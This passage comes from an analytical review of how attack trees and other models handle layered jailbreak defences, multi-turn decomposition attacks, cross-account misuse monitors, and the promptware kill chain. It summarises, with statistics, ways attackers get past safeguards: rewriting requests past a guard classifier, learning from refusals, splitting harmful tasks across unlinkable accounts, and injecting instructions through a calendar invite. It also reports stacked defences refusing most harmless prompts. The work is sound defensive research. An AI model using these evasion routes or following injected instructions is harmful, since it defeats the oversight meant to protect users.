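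The overlap is a better prediction than the product because it uses the result for each request. It was still too low by 10 percentage points for the six members and by 7 to 9 points for the pairs. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards, which testing each safeguard separately can't detect.

A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that the genetic search fails on some requests by chance. A request counts towards the overlap only if every search succeeds. If two runs against the undefended model each had a 74% success rate, and their results had a correlation of 0.62, both would succeed on only 67% of the requests. This is close to the overlaps of 65%, 67% and 67% for the first three pairs in the table, so the gap for those pairs could appear even if the safeguards did nothing. Requiring six successes lowers the overlap further.

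The measured results are still a good guide to what the layers add. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member. Together, the six layers other than the guard lowered attack success to 57%, from 65% for the best of them alone. With the guard included, the full stack failed 7 times in 300 attempts and the guard alone failed 9 times, a difference too small to credit to the other six layers.

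### A different attack finds a different weak layer

Keeping the guard and removing everything else would be risky, although these results might seem to support it. The rewriting attack succeeded against the guard 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the genetic search, even though it usually tried only 24 prompts per request and the genetic search tried 720.

The genetic search builds prompts by combining stock sentences, and the guard flags the result as an attempted jailbreak. The other attack rewrites the request itself until the guard classifies it as harmless. Without any safeguard, this attack succeeded only 22% of the time, so the guard made little measurable difference. The refusal-priming prompt, which did nothing against the genetic search, reduced this attack's success rate to 7%.

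The guard still helps against an attacker who can use both methods. If an attempt counts as successful when either method worked, this attacker would succeed in 64 of the 300 attempts (21%) against the guard, compared with 228 (76%) against the undefended model. But 21% is seven times the success rate of the genetic search alone.

Analysts also have to avoid multiplying rates from different attacks. The best results in the earlier table are 3% for the guard, against the genetic search, and 7% for the refusal-priming prompt, against the rewriting attack. Multiplying them gives 0.2%, which doesn't apply to either attack, because the priming prompt had no measurable effect against the genetic search and the guard had hardly any against the rewriting attack. The correlation formula can't correct this mistake, because the two rates don't describe the same set of attacks.

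### Refusing harmless requests

A stack is meant to answer harmless requests, and we can use the gates to predict how often it will. The stack should answer a harmless prompt if every member admits it and refuse if any member refuses, so refusal is an OR gate. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the seven members separately, 60 of the 100 harmless prompts drew a refusal from at least one. The assembled stack should therefore have refused 60% of them.

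The stack refused 83% of the prompts. These were the 60 expected prompts and 23 others that no member had refused on its own. All three repetitions gave the same result, and nobody was searching for prompts that the stack would refuse, so chance failures in a search can't explain the difference.

This happens because some members change what the model receives, rather than only admitting or blocking a prompt. The refusal-priming prompt changes the model's instructions, and the perturbation vote replaces the original prompt with altered copies. The model might answer a harmless question under either change alone, but refuse a misspelled copy of it when also instructed to be cautious. These changes also affect the model's internal activity, which the probes read.

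Correlation between the members' separate decisions can't account for the 23 extra refusals, because the OR gate already takes those decisions as input for each prompt. The gate's logic is wrong here because the result of the members working together doesn't depend only on their separate decisions. A correct tree would need a separate leaf for the combination, as with the combined jailbreak techniques in the previous section.

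The members tended to refuse the same prompts, which lowered the predicted rate to 60%, but their interactions then raised the rate to the measured 83%. The totals alone would have hidden both effects, because the expected rate would have been 81% if the members had refused independently.

Another set of 400 harmless prompts was chosen to test for excessive caution. At least one member refused 90% of them, and the assembled stack refused 398. Vicuna without safeguards refused 16%.

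The extra layers added little protection for the number of harmless prompts they refused. The guard alone let through 3% of the genetic search's attacks and refused 26% of the 100 harmless prompts, while all seven members together let through 2% and refused 83%. The six members without the guard let through 57% of the attacks and refused 82% of the harmless prompts.

Interactions could also help an attacker. The perturbation vote is the same kind of defence that made fluent jailbreaks more successful in the tests by Pratap and colleagues. On Llama 2, the search succeeded 50% of the time against the vote and 15% of the time against the undefended model. Most of that difference came from better prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed took one set of prompts from the search against the vote and ran it both ways. The prompts worked 53% of the time with the vote and 42% without it, a gap that could be due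 to chance. On Vicuna, the same vote reduced success.

### What the study can't measure

Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b are small models from 2023, and the study covers only single messages, so the 57% is not an estimate for a current commercial assistant. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose the weaker model as their main target because they could only measure whether safeguards fail at the same time if each one fails sometimes.

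Without safeguards, the attack on Llama 2 succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 requests, and the three estimates of the control were 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171, too far apart to use as a benchmark. The full stack let through none of 300 attempts, but it also refused all 500 harmless prompts. Without the guard, the stack let through 6.3% of attacks, compared with an overlap of 1.3%. The best of its six safeguards let through 5.3% on its own, so the other five added no measurable protection.

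The strongest current models would present the same problem. FAR.AI's tests, for example, found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and a test with no successful attacks can't show whether a model's safeguards share a weakness. Alotaibi and Ahmed consider it an open problem to measure correlation in stacks this effective.

Errors by the automated judge matter less to their main finding. One of the two researchers read 618 replies without seeing the judge's verdicts and counted more successful jailbreaks than the judge did. Using these labels where available lowered the control from 0.620 to 0.594, and none of the 15 pairs without the guard was then above it.

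### When another layer still helps

Correlated safeguards can still be worth having. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.4, adding the second safeguard reduces the attacker's success rate from 10% to 4.6%. The reduction would be larger if the safeguards were independent, but the second one still stops more than half of the attacks that get past the first. A second safeguard helps unless it stops nothing that the first one lets through or it interferes with the rest of the stack.

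Luo and Han's tests of 15 defences are the best evidence for layering. They sorted the defences into those that screen the prompt, those that modify it and those that screen the conversation after the reply. They tested combinations within each stage and dropped those that degraded the model's ordinary answers too much. They then tested the rest against five representative attacks and combined the best candidates across stages. No single defence was best everywhere, but well-chosen combinations gave substantial protection with little loss of quality. Lu and colleagues' combined defence, which kept the success rates of several attacks below 1%, also supports layering.

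This result is compatible with the 83% refusal rate. Luo and Han compared the quality of answers to normal instructions, whereas Alotaibi and Ahmed used harmless prompts close to forbidden subjects. A stack can answer everyday requests well and still refuse most harmless questions near forbidden subjects. Luo and Han also chose combinations by how well they worked, while Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled a fixed set to study how its members failed.

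The kind of check may matter as well as the number. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) found that pairs of language-model judges missed the same harmful agent actions much more often than multiplying their individual miss rates would predict. When a rule-based check was paired with one judge, the rate at which both missed was close to the prediction. Neither result was tested against an attacker who adapted to the checks.

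A defender considering another layer can first test it on the prompts that already get past the existing stack. The number it stops is more informative than its average block rate, which may come mostly from attacks that would have failed anyway. The defender then has to try new attacks on the full stack, using more than one method, and run harmless prompts through it, because the added layer may change both what attackers try and how the other layers behave.

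## What does a tree miss when an attack runs over several messages?

Over several messages, an attacker can use each reply to adjust the next request, or collect part of what they want from each reply. Attack trees handle both badly. They have no place for a choice that depends on the result of the previous step. When the attacker collects parts, the tree correctly describes what they need, but none of its steps is something a defender would normally want to block.

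### Choosing after seeing the reply

*Adversarial Formal Semantics of Attack Trees and Related Problems* (Brihaye, Pinchinat and Terefenko, 2022) illustrates the problem of choice with a thief and a guard. A building has two street doors, and the guard can watch only one at a time. While he walks between them, he watches neither. The thief wants to get in unseen, so the tree is an OR gate with two children, "enter by door 1 unseen" and "enter by door 2 unseen".

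In the path reading from the second section, an attack is any sequence of events that ends in success. Going to door 1 counts as an attack because the guard might go to door 2 at the same moment, and going to door 2 counts for the same reason. Because such an attack may depend on luck, Brihaye and colleagues propose a stricter reading, in which an attack is a strategy, meaning a rule that chooses the thief's next move based on everything that has happened so far. A strategy counts only if it succeeds whatever the guard does.

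The thief can always get in by waiting until the guard has picked a door and then using the other one. But no strategy guarantees entry by door 1, because the guard can go there and stay, and the same is true of door 2. An OR gate fails when all its children fail, so the tree would wrongly show that the thief can't guarantee entry. Neither child contains the winning strategy, because each commits the thief to a particular door. An analyst therefore can't work out the strategies for an OR gate from the strategies for its children.

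The same problem affects probabilities. Suppose the guard picks each door half the time. A thief who chooses a door in advance gets in unseen 50% of the time, while one who first checks where the guard is gets in every time. Taking the larger of the two doors' values gives 50% at the root, and the fault-tree rule for independent events gives 75%, so neither matches the second thief's success rate.

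A sequential AND, which requires steps in a stated order, doesn't fix this. Brihaye and colleagues also give each door its own sequential branch, in which the thief starts outside and then enters by that door. The thief has no sure strategy for either branch alone, but still has one for the OR gate above them. The tree now orders the steps correctly, but it still can't represent a thief who chooses between the branches after the first step. Defence nodes don't help either, because they represent countermeasures rather than an opponent's moves.

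An analyst could add "watch the guard, then use the other door" as a third leaf. This works for one choice between two doors, but a conversation would need far too many leaves. Suppose an attacker has three options for each message, and each reply is either an answer or a refusal. Three messages allow 27 fixed plans but 2,187 strategies, because a strategy specifies a message for every series of replies that could come before it. Four messages allow 81 fixed plans and more than 14 million strategies.

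Brihaye and colleagues' standard is too strict for jailbreaks, since a strategy that worked 99 times in 100 would not count as an attack. But their objection to the OR gate still applies. In another survey titled *SoK*, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) describe attacks over several messages as a loop in which the attacker revises the strategy after each reply. In one of their tests against GPT-4o, a fixed plan succeeded 54% of the time, while an agent that revised its plan succeeded 82% with the same number of turns. The agent did better on all four models tested, but it also had more planning resources, so feedback may not explain the whole gain.

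### What a refusal reveals

A padlock with three dials of ten positions each shows how much feedback can help an attacker. If the lock only opens or stays shut, a thief may have to try all 1,000 combinations. If each dial clicks when it is right, the thief can set them one at a time in at most 30 tries. Both locks have the same AND gate in an attack tree, because all three dials must be right in either case.

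Attackers have defeated layered systems by finding a separate way round each safeguard, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic. A refusal that shows which safeguard produced it helps them do this. A defender can give every refusal the same wording and delay, but it is hard to hide its source completely. For example, if an output filter cuts off a half-written answer, the attacker knows that the request got past every earlier safeguard.

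An attacker learns that an attempt failed even if every refusal is identical. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao et al., 2026) simulated attackers who could see only whether the service allowed or blocked each request. Attackers who always presented their requests in the same way had a median success rate of 47.2% across 3,072 simulated settings. Those who used a standard learning algorithm to choose between presentations reached 99.4%. The defender learns less from the same decision, because a block doesn't reveal whether the person was an attacker or an ordinary user.

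In this simulation, the service treated each new attempt as if the earlier ones had never happened. A service that limits attempts or becomes stricter after a refusal would give attackers fewer chances to learn.

### A secret in harmless parts

Splitting a task across messages can work even if the attacker doesn't react to the replies. Suppose an office assistant has instructions not to tell Ana about her surprise party. She asks which rooms are booked on Friday, which colleagues are busy at four o'clock, and what the kitchen has ordered. The assistant replies that the large meeting room is booked, all her colleagues are busy, and the kitchen has ordered a cake. Together, these answers reveal the party, although no single one does.

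An AND gate with three leaves represents this correctly. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) similarly defines a decomposition attack as a series of requests that together can achieve a harmful aim, although none can alone. The series may include unnecessary requests, but even a minimal attack needs at least two requests.

It is hard to choose where to put a defence node, because each leaf is a question that colleagues also ask for ordinary reasons. Blocking any one of the questions would stop Ana, who needs all three answers, but it would also turn away everyone else who asks it. If 40 people a day ask about rooms, 25 about calendars and 5 about kitchen orders, refusing the questions about kitchen orders turns away the fewest people.

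Sun and colleagues calculated how many harmless requests a defender would have to refuse to stop attacks on 91 programming tasks. Models refuse each task as a whole but will help with its parts when asked for them separately. The researchers also collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same parts. For each task, an ideal defender could block whichever part the fewest ordinary users wanted. This would stop every attacker who didn't retry, but it would refuse 17.5% of the harmless requests. Stopping a quarter of the tasks would mean refusing 2.2%.

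Another option is to answer with less detail. Nishihara, Souma and colleagues (2022), in *On Validating Attack Trees with Attack Effects*, give each node an effect and check whether the children's effects together produce the parent's. They describe a countermeasure by how much of the effect remains after it is applied. The office assistant could say that the kitchen has placed an order without saying what the order is for. Ana would learn less, but so would a colleague with a good reason to ask.

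### Reading the whole exchange

A defender who wants to refuse fewer people has to judge requests together. Li and colleagues distinguish monitors that see one turn, a whole conversation, or several linked conversations. A monitor can usually detect gradual escalation from the whole conversation, but it has to link conversations to detect a task that someone has split across them.

How the monitor combines what it reads also matters. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026), a proposed defence with several checks, cites an analysis that found that averaging the risk of each turn was not enough. Ana's questions would each score close to zero, so their average would too.

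Cunningham and colleagues tested a system that reads each reply together with the request that produced it. Anthropic's earlier system had one filter for requests and another for replies, so the reply filter could miss a reply whose meaning depended on the request. The newer system, an exchange classifier, checks the request first, then keeps checking the reply in the context of that request while the protected model writes it.

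Testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, an attack counts as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Weaknesses per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
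|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The two-stage version screens everything with a classifier that uses little compute and sends only suspicious exchanges to a better classifier. In the final system, the first stage is a probe that reads the protected model's internal activity and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

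Testers found few weaknesses in either system. If the exchange classifier were no harder to beat than the separate filters, it would still do at least this well by chance about a quarter of the time. The time testers needed is further evidence in its favour. Four attacks on the separate filters got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did, and it took 100 hours.

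Testers found no such attack on the final system in about 1,700 hours. Experts outside the testing programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. Anthropic's announcement, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

The refusal rate of 0.05% covers all production traffic, most of which presumably has nothing to do with weapons, so it doesn't measure how often the system refuses harmless questions from biologists. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

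An exchange classifier, which judges the request and the answer together, also changes the example tree. In that tree, getting the request past the input filter (1.1) and getting the answer past the output filter (1.3) are separate children of an AND gate. With an exchange classifier, an analyst can't assign a value to a disguised answer without knowing which request produced it, so the two nodes have to become one, with combinations of request and answer as its leaves.

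*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents TurnGate, a monitor that reads the conversation so far, the new question and the answer the model is about to give. It tries to block the first answer that would make the conversation sufficient for harm, which would complete the AND gate. Blocking earlier may refuse someone who would never have gone further, and blocking later lets the attacker finish.

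TurnGate has to read the answer because the same question can be safe or harmful depending on how the model responds. If the assistant tells Ana only that the kitchen has placed an order, she still doesn't know about the cake. A monitor that reads only her questions has to predict how much the answers will reveal.

Shen and colleagues built a dataset of 8,000 harmful conversations and 8,000 harmless ones on related subjects, and marked the first answer in each harmful conversation that completed what the attacker needed. They report that the monitor TurnGate detects harmful intent much better than earlier monitors and seldom refuses harmless conversations. But the evaluator that marked the conversations was given the attacker's aim, while TurnGate, in use, has to infer it from a few questions that may fit many aims.

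An earlier system, described in *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025), reads the dialogue and warns the protected model about hidden intent. It reduced attack success by 51.2% and left the model's general capability about the same. Those results don't show how often it makes the model refuse harmless conversations.

### Reading across accounts

If Ana uses a different account for each question, a monitor that reads one conversation at a time sees three ordinary questions. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues describe a real case, which Anthropic reported in 2025, in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026). Attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against thirty targets and divided the operation into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

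Brown and colleagues built a monitor that compares sessions as requests arrive. It gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model reads them together and decides whether to refuse the latest one.

The monitor was tested on simulated attacks hidden among harmless conversations with coding and web agents. An attack counted as detected if the monitor refused at least one of the harmful requests in it.

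| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | What the monitor reads | Attacks detected | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | one conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | several accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | one conversation | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | several accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Reading across accounts helps, but even a low rate of false refusals affects many people. If 272 attack conversations are hidden among 27,200 harmless ones, a rate of 1.47% would mean refusals in about 400 harmless conversations, which is more than the number of attack conversations. Refusing one request also doesn't stop an attacker who can ask again.

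Repeated attempts can also give the defender evidence. Six testers with full access to the monitor spent two months attacking it. To Brown and colleagues' surprise, it caught ordinary jailbreaks as well as split tasks, because the testers reused variants of the same attack across accounts. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions.

### When ordinary users want the same parts

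Sun and colleagues reach a much more pessimistic conclusion about attackers whose accounts the service can't link. Suppose three coworkers each ask one of the party questions for their own reasons, or Ana asks all three from accounts that nobody can connect to her. The assistant could receive the same requests in both cases, so no monitor could distinguish them. The cases differ in who combines the answers, and that happens outside the service. Sun and colleagues prove that the model's draft answers and internal activity can't reveal this difference either, since both depend only on what the service received.

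They tested eight practical monitors, including a version of Brown and colleagues' design. They allowed each monitor to refuse at most 1% of harmless requests for the same parts and 0.5% of unrelated requests. In the main test, the best monitor within these limits still let 97.6% of attacks succeed on the first attempt.

Two idealized monitors had information that the practical ones lacked. The first was told exactly which part of a task each request supplied. When it kept a single record for all users, it stopped every attack but refused 22% of the harmless requests for the same parts. When it kept a separate record for each account, it refused none of those requests but stopped no attacks from fresh accounts. The second monitor was told who would combine the answers, so it could block only the request that would complete a task. It stopped every attack and refused no harmless requests.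 The AND gate is the right rule for a monitor, but applying it also requires information about who holds which parts.

Sun and colleagues' results probably differ from Brown and colleagues' largely because of the harmless traffic. Brown and colleagues used general coding and web conversations as background, so a group of similar suspicious requests was a useful warning. Sun and colleagues made sure that ordinary users wanted exactly the same parts as the attacker. In a separate test on new kinds of task, they varied how common those users were. With one harmless request for each of the attacker's, the best monitor within the limits held attack success to 40% on the first attempt. With about 11.6 harmless requests for each of the attacker's, at least 99% of attacks succeeded. Public data don't show which is closer to a real service's traffic, and the study's tasks were synthetic.

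With one harmless request for each of the attacker's, retries raised attack success from 40% on the first attempt to 84% within five. Retries help attackers because they keep the parts they already have. Suppose a task has three parts and each attempt at a part succeeds 20% of the time, independently of the others. With one attempt at each part, the AND gate gives a 0.8% chance of getting all three. With up to ten attempts at each, the chance is (1 − 0.8¹⁰)³, or 71%. If the attacker had to get all three in the same attempt, the chance of success within ten attempts would be only 7.7%.

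Sun and colleagues conclude that defenders need evidence or limits beyond the requests themselves. A service could link accounts more reliably, make new ones expensive, or control what people can do with the answers. An analyst can represent the first two by adding the leaf "obtain enough accounts that the service can't link" to the AND gate and attaching a defence node to it. These defences don't require blocking questions about rooms or cakes, but ordinary users may have to give up some privacy, and some may lose access.

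### Adding a leaf for going unnoticed

An analyst might also try to fix the tree by adding the leaf "the combined exchange goes unnoticed". This is logically correct, because Ana learns about the party only if she gets all three answers before anyone stops her. A monitor that reads the whole exchange also fits naturally as a defence node on the new leaf.

But the analyst can't give this leaf a value independently of the others. Ana's chance of going unnoticed depends on which questions she asks, how many accounts she uses and how often she has to try again. A tester can measure it only by running complete attacks, as with the combined techniques in the sixth section, and those runs already measure the overall success rate that the AND gate is meant to calculate.

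The list of parts can still help the defender choose where to intervene. It shows which answers the attacker needs, so the defender can count how many ordinary users ask for each. It also shows what else the attack requires, such as extra accounts or a model that can assemble the answers.

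## Which models could repair or replace the gates?

Other models can represent techniques that weaken each other when combined, but most of them need more measurements than an attack tree. We can compare them using a made-up example in which a plain request gets forbidden help 2% of the time. Either giving the model a role or encoding the request raises the rate to 10%, but using both raises it only to 5%. An OR gate can't produce that 5%, because it gives 10% if it takes the larger of the two techniques' values and 19% if it treats them as independent chances.

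### Adding NOT gates

A NOT gate is 1 when its child is 0, and 0 when its child is 1. An analyst can use it to state that an attack succeeds with either the role or the encoding, but not both. The resulting tree isn't monotone, because adding the encoding to an attack that succeeds with the role makes it fail.

The original fault-tree method had no NOT gates, according to *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025), and engineers have long debated their use. The paper gives an example in which a part that works properly helps cause an accident. Gas leaks from a pipe beyond a safety valve. If the safety valve fails to close, the gas can build up and explode if there is a spark. If the safety valve closes, pressure builds up behind it. If a relief valve then fails to release the gas, the pipe bursts near a permanent source of ignition and the gas explodes there.

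The minimal sets are {leak, safety valve fails, spark} and {leak, safety valve works, relief valve fails}. This tree isn't monotone either. A leak and a failed relief valve cause an explosion, but if the safety valve fails too and there is no spark, nothing explodes. So an analyst can't conclude that a set of failures causes the accident just because it contains a smaller set that does.

Engineers can simplify this tree by deleting "safety valve works", since valves nearly always work. If each of the four failures has a 5% probability, the deletion raises the calculated probability of an explosion from 0.250% to 0.262%. This simplification doesn't work for the jailbreak tree, because attackers choose whether to encode a request. "No encoding" therefore isn't nearly certain, and deleting it brings back the OR gate.

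NOT gates are also all or nothing, so they cannot represent the 5% success rate of the role and the encoding together. An inhibit gate passes an event upwards only if a stated condition holds, and the analyst can give that condition a probability. Four inhibit gates could hold the success rates for neither technique, the role alone, the encoding alone and both. They would reproduce the example exactly, but only because somebody has already measured all four rates.

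### Replacing gates with tables

A Bayesian network replaces each gate with a table that gives the probability of an event for every combination of its inputs.

| Role | Encoding | OR gate | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0% | 2% |
| yes | no | 100% | 10% |
| no | yes | 100% | 10% |
| yes | yes | 100% | 5% |

Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021) point out in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* that attack trees and fault trees are special cases of Bayesian networks. They compared 14 ways of studying accidents and attacks together, using the example of a door that should be unlocked in a fire and locked against a burglar. Standard trees can't express this conflict, but a Bayesian network can, because its tables allow a locked door to raise the risk from fire and lower the risk of burglary. They also find gates easier to read, because the reader of a network has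 to work out from the tables how its events combine.

A network can also represent a shared cause. The two detectors from earlier each miss 2% of easy attacks and 18% of hard ones, and the two kinds of attack are equally common. An analyst can add a node for the attack's difficulty and connect it to both detectors. An attack that gets past the first detector has a 90% chance of being hard, so its chance of also getting past the second is 0.9 × 18% + 0.1 × 2% = 16.4%, instead of the 10% that independence would give.

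The tables double in size with each added technique, so a node with 12 techniques needs 4,096 rows and one with 67 needs about 10²⁰. A common shortcut, the noisy-OR, gives each technique an independent chance of success and adds a background rate for the plain request. It needs only three numbers in the example, but it predicts 17.3% for the role and encoding together because it again assumes that an extra technique can't lower the chance of success.

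Kordy and colleagues mention the Choquet integral as another way to include interactions. It gives a weight to each child under a node and to every group of children. In its standard form, a group can't weigh less than a smaller group inside it. An analyst could use it for techniques that reinforce or duplicate each other, but not for the encoded role.

Security analysts often build Bayesian networks with the same assumptions as attack trees. *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2015) assumes that exploiting a weakness on one computer doesn't change the chance of exploiting the same or a similar weakness on another. It also assumes that attackers don't improve during an attack, partly because success rates in a network change over days or weeks. A jailbreaker, however, can learn from every reply. *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference*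 (2016) makes similar assumptions and acknowledges that reasonable probabilities are hard to find for undiscovered weaknesses.

Analysts can ask experts for estimates when measurements are missing. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* presents tentative results for nine models of AI-assisted cyber attacks, based on a structured survey of human experts. It also experiments with language models acting as experts. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity's *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks whose nodes draw on tests of AI systems, with phishing as a case study.

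Writing out the network lets experts see where they disagree, according to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about one such project. The post describes the project's main limitation as its reliance on only two cybersecurity benchmarks. Some experts objected that the benchmark task they received had little to do with the attack step they had to estimate. A table for the encoded role would have the same problem if experts estimated its figures after seeing only the separate success rates.

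### Following an attack from state to state

An attack graph shows the states a system can be in and the actions that move it from one to another. An attack is a path from a starting state to one where the attacker has reached a goal. Konsta and colleagues explain that, unlike a tree, the graph can have several goals and can contain loops, for example when an attacker repeats a failed action.

A graph of states can represent some of what a tree misses in a conversation. Suppose a first request succeeds 10% of the time, but a second request in the same conversation succeeds only 4% of the time because the model has already refused once. An attacker who makes both requests in one conversation has a 13.6% chance of success, while one who starts a new conversation for the second request has a 19% chance if the two attempts are independent. To represent both options, the graph needs a state for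 "refused" and an arrow from it back to the start for opening a new conversation.

Complete state graphs quickly become too large to use. *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis*, a 2002 paper by Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, describes an earlier test with only five computers and eight kinds of exploit. The software took two hours and produced 5,948 states and 68,364 arrows. Their alternative records separate facts, such as whether the attacker can run commands on a particular computer, and would need at most 229 nodes for the same problem.

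To make this work, Ammann and colleagues assume that no action interferes with the attacker's ability to take another. Because the attacker never loses an ability, the analysis time grows polynomially instead of exponentially. They argue that this assumption is realistic for most network attacks. For example, one exploit uses up a free connection on a computer that a second exploit needs, which should block the second, but a clever attacker can switch the connection back and forth. Their laboratory spent more than a year encoding exploits from training sessions for penetration testers and found none that fitted the assumption worse than this.

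The assumption is less convincing for jailbreaks. Encoding a request can undo the benefit of the role, and a refusal stays in the conversation. The provider may also suspend the attacker's account, and Ammann and colleagues explicitly leave out attackers who get caught.

An analyst can drop the assumption and return to full states, but then has to decide what counts as a state. Using the complete text of the conversation is accurate but gives far too many states. It is more practical to use a few broad states, such as "new conversation", "refused", "partly answered" and "account suspended", and testers can estimate the chance of moving between them from records of complete attacks. However, two conversations in the "refused" state may have very different chances of success, depending on what the attacker asked and how the model replied.

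### The promptware kill chain

A staged chain gives the typical order of an attack instead of every route through it. The security term is "kill chain", because a defender who breaks one link may stop the rest. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, apply the idea to attacks on applications built around language models. Schneier, whose 1999 article popularized attack trees, is one of the paper's four authors. The chain has seven stages:

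1. Initial access: the attacker's instructions reach the model, often through a web page or an e-mail.
2. Privilege escalation: a jailbreak gets the model to do something it would otherwise refuse.
3. Reconnaissance: the instructions make the model look for data and tools it can use.
4. Persistence: the instructions remain in the application's memory or in documents it will read again.
5. Command and control: the model fetches new instructions from the attacker.
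6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other users, devices or programs.
7. Action on objective: the attacker steals data, transfers money or causes some other harm.

Brodt and colleagues say that attackers can skip stages in the list, merge them or carry them out at the same time. Of the 36 studies and real incidents they examined, 3 covered two stages, 11 covered three, 13 covered four and 9 covered five. None covered more than five, so every one of these attacks would count as a failure if the list were modelled as a sequential AND with seven children, which it resembles.

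In one demonstration, researchers put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked Google's assistant about upcoming meetings, the instructions led it to open a video-call program and secretly stream the user's camera. The attack included neither reconnaissance nor command and control. The three attacks with only two stages didn't include a jailbreak either. If the instructions ask for something the model would do anyway, the attacker may only need to get them to the model.

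The share of attacks with at least four stages rose from none of 3 in 2023 to 7 of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 in 2025–2026. These are prominent cases, many of them demonstrations by researchers, so the figures show what has become possible but not how often criminals carry out such attacks.

An analyst needs only a description of each incident to use the chain. It can also correct a narrow focus on the model. In a shorter article with the same title, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) advise defenders to assume that malicious instructions will get in, and to limit what happens afterwards. But the chain has no rule for calculating a probability or a cost, and it treats jailbreaking as a single stage, so an analyst can't use it to show that an encoded role works less often than the role alone.

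### Fitting interactions to test results

Regression uses test results to estimate how much each technique changes the chance of success. Logistic regression, the usual kind for yes-or-no outcomes, works with odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In the example, the odds are 1 to 49 for the plain request and 1 to 9 for either technique alone, so each technique multiplies the odds by 49/9, or about 5.4.

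Without an interaction, using both techniques multiplies the odds by 5.4 twice. This gives 49 to 81, or a success rate of about 38%. The measured rate is 5%, so the regression needs another term:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁R + b₂E + b₃RE

Here p is the success rate, R is 1 if the attacker uses the role, and E is 1 if the attacker encodes the request. The values are b₀ = −3.89 and b₁ = b₂ = 1.69. The last term applies only when the attacker uses both techniques, and b₃ has to be about −2.44 to lower the prediction from 38% to 5%.

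| Rule | Predicted success with both techniques |
|---|---|
| OR gate, larger value | 10% |
| Noisy-OR | 17.3% |
| Add the two increases to 2% | 18% |
| OR gate, independent chances | 19% |
| Logistic regression, no interaction | 38% |
| Logistic regression with interaction | 5% |

A regression without the interaction term does worse here than any of the gates. The sign of that term depends on the scale. If the two techniques together had worked 25% of the time, that rate would have been above the 18% predicted by adding the increases but below the 38% predicted by multiplying the odds. The logistic interaction would then be negative, even though the combination worked much better than either technique alone. An analyst therefore has to compare the predicted rates with and without a technique to find out whether it lowers the success rate.

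*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses the additive scale. It defines the interaction as the actual result minus the sum of the baseline and the separate changes, which in the example is 5 − (2 + 8 + 8) = −13 percentage points. Its design would suit jailbreak research, although the study itself is about code generation. It tests all 27 combinations of a prompt's format, persona and urgency, with three versions of each.

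Averages can hide an interaction. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a review of trials that test several treatments at once, defines a treatment's main effect as the average of its effects with and without the other treatment. The encoding adds 8 points to a plain request but subtracts 5 when combined with a role, so its main effect is +1.5 points. FAR.AI's marginal lift is also this kind of average. A technique with almost no lift might therefore be useless everywhere, or very helpful in some combinations and harmful in others.

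Tests of AI systems have found strong interactions. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compares attacks on AI agents when the attacker's text arrives in different places, such as the output of a tool. The place had almost no effect when averaged across models, but it had large effects on individual models, and these differed from model to model. Allowing for these differences improved the statistical fit by 1,351.5 on a standard measure, where the improvement would average about 26 if the place affected every model in the same way.

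A regression can estimate only the interactions that the analyst includes. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) estimates effects for the model, the type of prompt and the attack strategy, with an interaction between model and type of prompt. It identifies role play as an effective strategy, but its regression has no interaction between strategy and model, so it can't show whether the effect of role play differs between models. It does account for some prompts being easier than others, which avoids part of the error from averaging over requests.

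Rare successes make interactions hard to measure. With 100 attempts for each of the four cases in the example, the 95% interval for b₃ runs from about −4.3 to −0.5. With 500, it narrows to between −3.3 and −1.6. The plain request succeeds so rarely that it contributes more than half of the uncertainty, so a tester should give it extra attempts.

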